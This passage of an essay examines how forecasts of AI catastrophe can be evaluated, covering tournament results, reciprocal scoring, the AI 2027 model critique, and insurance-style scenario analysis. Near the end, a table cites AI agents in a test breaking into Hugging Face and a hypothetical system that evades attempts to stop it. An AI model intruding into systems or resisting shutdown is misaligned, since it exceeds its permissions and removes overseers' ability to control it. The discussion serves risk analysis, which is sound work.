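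Companies can revise their threshold definitions and remain accountable if they let readers compare the old wording with the new. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 7 August and 1 September, so readers could see that its evidence had changed but its standard hadn't. A company that has to change a definition could announce the change before testing the next model, then publish its verdict on that model under both versions. If the model is below the new threshold but above the old one, readers will know that the verdict depends on the revision and can judge the company's reasons for making it.

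## Grading forecasts about systems nobody has observed

OpenAI could run Astra before deciding how dangerous it was, but the AI of 2040 doesn't exist yet. Anyone grading forecasts about it now needs substitutes for the outcome, such as nearer-term events, the forecaster's other estimates, the opinions of rival forecasters, and the structure of the model behind the forecast.

### What an uneventful year shows

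Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. The first then gives a year without a catastrophe a 99 per cent chance, and the second gives it 90 per cent. If such a year passes, the ratio of those probabilities is only 1.1, so someone who started with even odds between the two forecasters should now favour the lower estimate by about 52 to 48.

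If the annual risk is constant and the years are independent, each year without the event favours a forecast of 1 per cent a year over one of 10 per cent by a factor of 1.1. It would take 32 such years for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1. Separating 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent by the same standard would take about 330 years.

Even this is optimistic, because few people who worry about advanced AI think the risk is constant. Most expect it to stay low until AI reaches some level of ability. A forecaster who expects all the danger after 2035 and one who expects none at all both predict a quiet 2027, so a quiet 2027 would not be evidence for one over the other.

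### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They reason that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and they think forecasters cannot provide one.

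Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a theory. Nothing like AI extinction has happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

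That leaves forecasters' judgements, which differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events from a forecaster's track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a grader would need around a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily,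 the grader would still need around a hundred million.

The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them on rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores on ordinary events cancel out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent, and a tournament could be limited to those. About five of these events would happen, while the cautious forecaster would have expected ten. Larger exaggerations could be detected with fewer questions. If someone correctly gives 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance each, there is only a 5 per cent chance that none will happen.

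Graders can therefore detect the habit, but a forecaster who is good at estimating the risk of rare floods and bank failures may have no such skill with superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear for humanity's future are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, which they think encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range.

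The most damaging reply to the essay came from a commenter, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, as they claim. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a respectable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

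Defenders of forecasting add that people who refuse to give numbers are still guessing. A word like "negligible" is also an estimate, and different readers will take it to mean different probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a minister shouldn't treat 3 per cent as a measurement. But ministers have to decide anyway, and a decision not to act also depends on an opinion about the risk. The ministry that would buy a £10 million safeguard if the risk exceeded 5 per cent gets little help from estimates that range from almost zero to 12 per cent, but having no estimates wouldn't help it any more.

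### Why AGI forecasts lack validation

Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter of their RAND report to the same problem in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived yet. Forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Most of the influential models come from one team or one person, and some need inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, that are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

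The measurements are also not always independent. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to the RAND report, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, which is a good reason to compare its claims with other evidence. Its summary of the 95 early AI predictions matches Armstrong and Sotala's own findings. It also says that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, became a target the industry planned around. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the same account.

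Other claims are too strong. The report finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI experts and superforecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute had by then scored both groups on the same questions. It also says that independent researchers have not systematically looked for coding errors in influential models, but a blogger had done much of that work on the model behind *AI 2027*. It treats the move towards earlier AGI dates as a robust signal because several independent methods show it, but warns elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors.

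Moore's law is a forecast that helped make itself true, but a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance if the government does nothing and a 2 per cent chance if it acts, and the government acts whenever a trusted forecast is above 5 per cent. If the forecaster announces 10 per cent, the government acts and the chance falls to 2 per cent. If the forecaster announces 2 per cent, the government does nothing and the chance is 10 per cent. Any single number the forecaster announces will therefore be wrong once the government responds to it. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both numbers and saying which policy each one assumes.

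### Testing rival views with milestones

A nearer event can separate two views of the distant future if they give it different probabilities. Suppose one view gives a milestone a probability of 0.8 and a rival view gives it 0.3. If a reader starts with even odds and the milestone arrives, the probability of the first view becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

so the odds move to about 73 to 27. If the deadline passes without the milestone, they move to 22 to 78, because the views gave that result 0.2 and 0.7. If both views had given the milestone 0.6, the odds would stay even whatever happened.

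Many popular milestones don't help settle disagreements about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast but don't consider extinction from AI an urgent problem. People who do consider it urgent would probably agree with the forecast too, so the exam results won't show who is right about the risk.

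Both sides also have to state their probabilities before the event. Afterwards, nearly anyone can explain why their view predicted it.

### Coherence, backtests and sensitivity

A coherence check compares a forecaster's estimates with one another. Take a forecaster who puts AI extinction at one in a million. She gives a 1 per cent chance to a huge cyberattack by AI, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The futures with an attack then contribute

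0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is already ten times her total. At least one of the three numbers has to change, and a grader can tell her so today. The check can't identify the wrong one, and a forecaster whose numbers fit together perfectly may still be mistaken about all of them.

J. Scott Armstrong recommended backtesting, which means using a model to forecast data that was withheld from it. Old published forecasts are an even better test, since nobody could have adjusted them afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a famous example from the first edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, published in 1995. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

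Unlike chess, general intelligence has no accepted rating scale that covers both people and machines. The chess forecast, like Shell's scenarios, is famous because it succeeded, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most other attempts to forecast AI progress have not been very effective. Even a good backtest covers only the kind of progress that has already happened, so it can't show whether a trend will continue once AI does most of the research.

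Experts in a 2020 Delphi study ranked how to validate partly unresolved forecasts among the most important research topics. Only 12 people completed the final round, but the problem is no less pressing six years later.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion changes when an input does. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent, but warns that averages are misleading when a forecaster multiplies several very uncertain probabilities. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

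Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each step is either 0.1 or 0.9. We consider both values equally likely.

| Steps with probability 0.9 | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent, although in half the cases it is below 1 per cent. A headline could accurately use either figure. The ministry should use the average to calculate its expected loss, and on that basis it should buy the safeguard. But research could be valuable because the risk varies so much between cases. If researchers learned that one particular step had a probability of 0.1, the average would fall to 2.5 per cent and the ministry would no longer need to buy the safeguard.

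### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another, which people can check within days. In their method, reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly assign forecasters with excellent records to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. Organisers can use it for events in 2050, or for questions with no objective outcome, such as which explanation is most insightful.

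Forecasters could try to win by guessing what others will say without thinking about the subject. But if the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to be capable and work hard, each team's best guess is that the other will end up near the truth, so both have a reason to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

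They regard reciprocal scoring as a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict outcomes that people can check. There is some evidence for the method. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring when forecasters predicted the effects of Covid-19 policies.

The method fails when nearly all the forecasters share an error. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, but almost everyone on both teams believes it is 10 per cent. Both teams' medians will be 10 per cent, so both will get perfect scores. A forecaster who correctly believes 1 per cent, and knows what the others think, will score best by answering 10. Adding more forecasters with the same belief makes the agreement look more impressive without making the forecast more accurate.

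Publishing a tournament's results makes this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in the next tournament can start from the published medians. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of these ideas so far is the tournament whose disagreements Narayanan and Kapoor cite. It ran from June to October 2022 and included 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments, and could earn bonuses for persuading others and for accurately predicting others' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

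| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(The AI row shows AI experts.)

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some later blamed the format. One had to wait more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by then. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hastily written.

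The experts may also have been unusual. About half dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists worry about human extinction. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

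The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Under reciprocal scoring, this counts in favour of the lower estimates. But it could also mean that people with moderate views find it easier to guess what a group will say.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

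| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

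The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. A ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 may be fairer. Even that is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone who predicts this well can still misjudge the danger.

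The bias towards rapid progress made the experts' forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

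The institute also compared people's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Readers therefore can't yet use the short-term scores to choose between 3 and 0.38 per cent, or to support any other estimate, including the average. The study could easily have missed a weak relationship, such as a true correlation of 0.1, because it had only 169 people. Its 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero.

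Better questions might have helped to show which group forecasts more accurately. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators, so most of those could not have separated them. A more promising question, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9 per cent and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99 per cent against the experts' 91 per cent, which is very weak evidence in their favour.

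### The dispute over the model behind AI 2027

A critic can find faults in a model long before its predictions can be tested. The forecast behind *AI 2027* included a model that readers could inspect, and in June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model.

Part of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon until AI could do the work of an AI company's best programmers. One version assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date and barely depends on how capable AI is today.

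The arithmetic is easy to check. If the first doubling takes 5 months, n doublings take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9^(n−1)) = 50 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

which never exceeds 50. Suppose the target is a horizon of about 170 hours, a month of full-time work:

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time if each doubling takes 5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
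| 0.6 seconds | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 0.6 millionths of a second | 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

If each doubling of the time an AI can work alone takes less time than the one before, an AI that can work for less than a millionth of a second is only 16 months behind one that can work for ten minutes. The date in a forecast like this depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and very little on measurements of AI.

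titotal also argued that there was little evidence for the shrinkage, because very different curves fit the same few data points. Other complaints were that parts of the written description didn't match the code, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated didn't show their model's actual curve.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted several mistakes and unclear explanations, agreed to fix most of them, and paid titotal a $500 reward. But they defended the idea that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete could take less time than the last. An AI that can complete any month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require many. They still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged critics to build a better model.

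At the end of 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, largely because it included less acceleration from AI that had automated only part of the research. Sarma and colleagues record that late in 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. The critique was only one of several possible reasons for the change, and he later moved his date for automated coding earlier again.

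titotal's objection doesn't show that the dates were wrong. METR's measurements ran close to the model's central curve in 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo later found. But this is weak evidence for shrinkage, because the curves start out almost the same. In the example above, the first three doublings take 15 months without shrinkage and 13.6 months with it. Scoring early predictions could hardly have revealed the problem, whereas reading the equation reveals it at once. By Amara's standard of plausible links, the weak link is the 10 per cent.

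### Pricing disasters that have not happened

All these methods begin with an existing forecast. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with disasters that nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that a separate group, insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and everyone would repeat the process regularly.

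A precedent is an American programme for terrorism insurance. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific imaginary attack, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario gives the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

Possible disasters fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. In the simplest model, expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose past kinds of AI accident happen once every five years and cost £10 million each, for an expected loss of £2 million a year. If scenario writers then think of an accident with a 1 per cent yearly chance and a cost of £5 billion, it adds £50 million. The total is now £52 million a year, and an analyst who used only past events would have missed 96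 per cent of it.

Imagining more disasters doesn't always raise the estimate of risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a vague fear can shrink once somebody spells out every step and the underwriters see how many things must go wrong. This is one reason to keep the underwriters separate from the scenario writers, who may find a frightening story too believable after spending weeks writing it. The underwriters must also check for overlap, because they could count the same power failure twice if two scenarios describe it in different words.

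The precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the terrorism exercise, insurers assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate what it would cost, but they don't estimate how likely the attack is. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full to estimates of likelihood, because an underwriter has no more past cases of AI catastrophe to work from than a superforecaster does. The procedure would still make the estimates more explicit, because each probability would belong to a specific chain of events whose links critics could dispute. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that the procedure can improve on using past losses alone under certain assumptions, but this doesn't show that real underwriters would produce accurate numbers.

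### From observed failures to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives no probability of extinction. It separates three levels of claims: what existing systems have shown, extrapolations about future systems, and claims about existential outcomes. Each level needs its own evidence. The examples below are not from the paper.

| Level | Example | Evidence needed |
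| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed mechanism | AI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face | Logs and repeated experiments |
| Plausible extrapolation | A more capable system evades attempts to stop it | Reasons to expect the mechanism to survive better safeguards and different conditions |
| Existential outcome | Humanity dies out | An account of why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail |

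Arguments about AI risk often move from one row of this table to a lower one without new evidence. A critic can accept every detail of the Hugging Face break-in and still ask why a more capable system would be impossible to stop. This also happens in reverse when someone shows that an extinction scenario is far-fetched and concludes that the break-in was harmless.

Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical path to disaster into seven stages: a dangerous process begins, has real effects, spreads widely, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, overwhelms efforts to preserve or rebuild society, and ends in a permanent loss. Each of the six transitions needs a separate argument. If each had a probability of 0.5, the probability of getting from the first stage to the last would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. At 0.9 each, it would be 53 per cent.

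A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of successive steps has to estimate each one assuming the earlier ones have happened. Rebuilding society looks likely today, but it would be less likely after a disaster that had defeated every attempt to stop it. There may also be several paths to disaster, so a low probability for one doesn't make the total low. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid a universal formula partly because the causes differ so much. People, for instance, can do severe harm by misusing a system that has little autonomy.

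They also distinguish three endings that forecasters often combine: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The AI Impacts survey covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, so we can't tell from its 10 per cent median how respondents divided the risk between them. The endings also differ in how people could grade them. Howard's clairvoyant could say whether any of them had happened, but people living under an AI government in 2100 could establish only that humans had lost their influence so far, and no later date would let them confirm that the loss was permanent.
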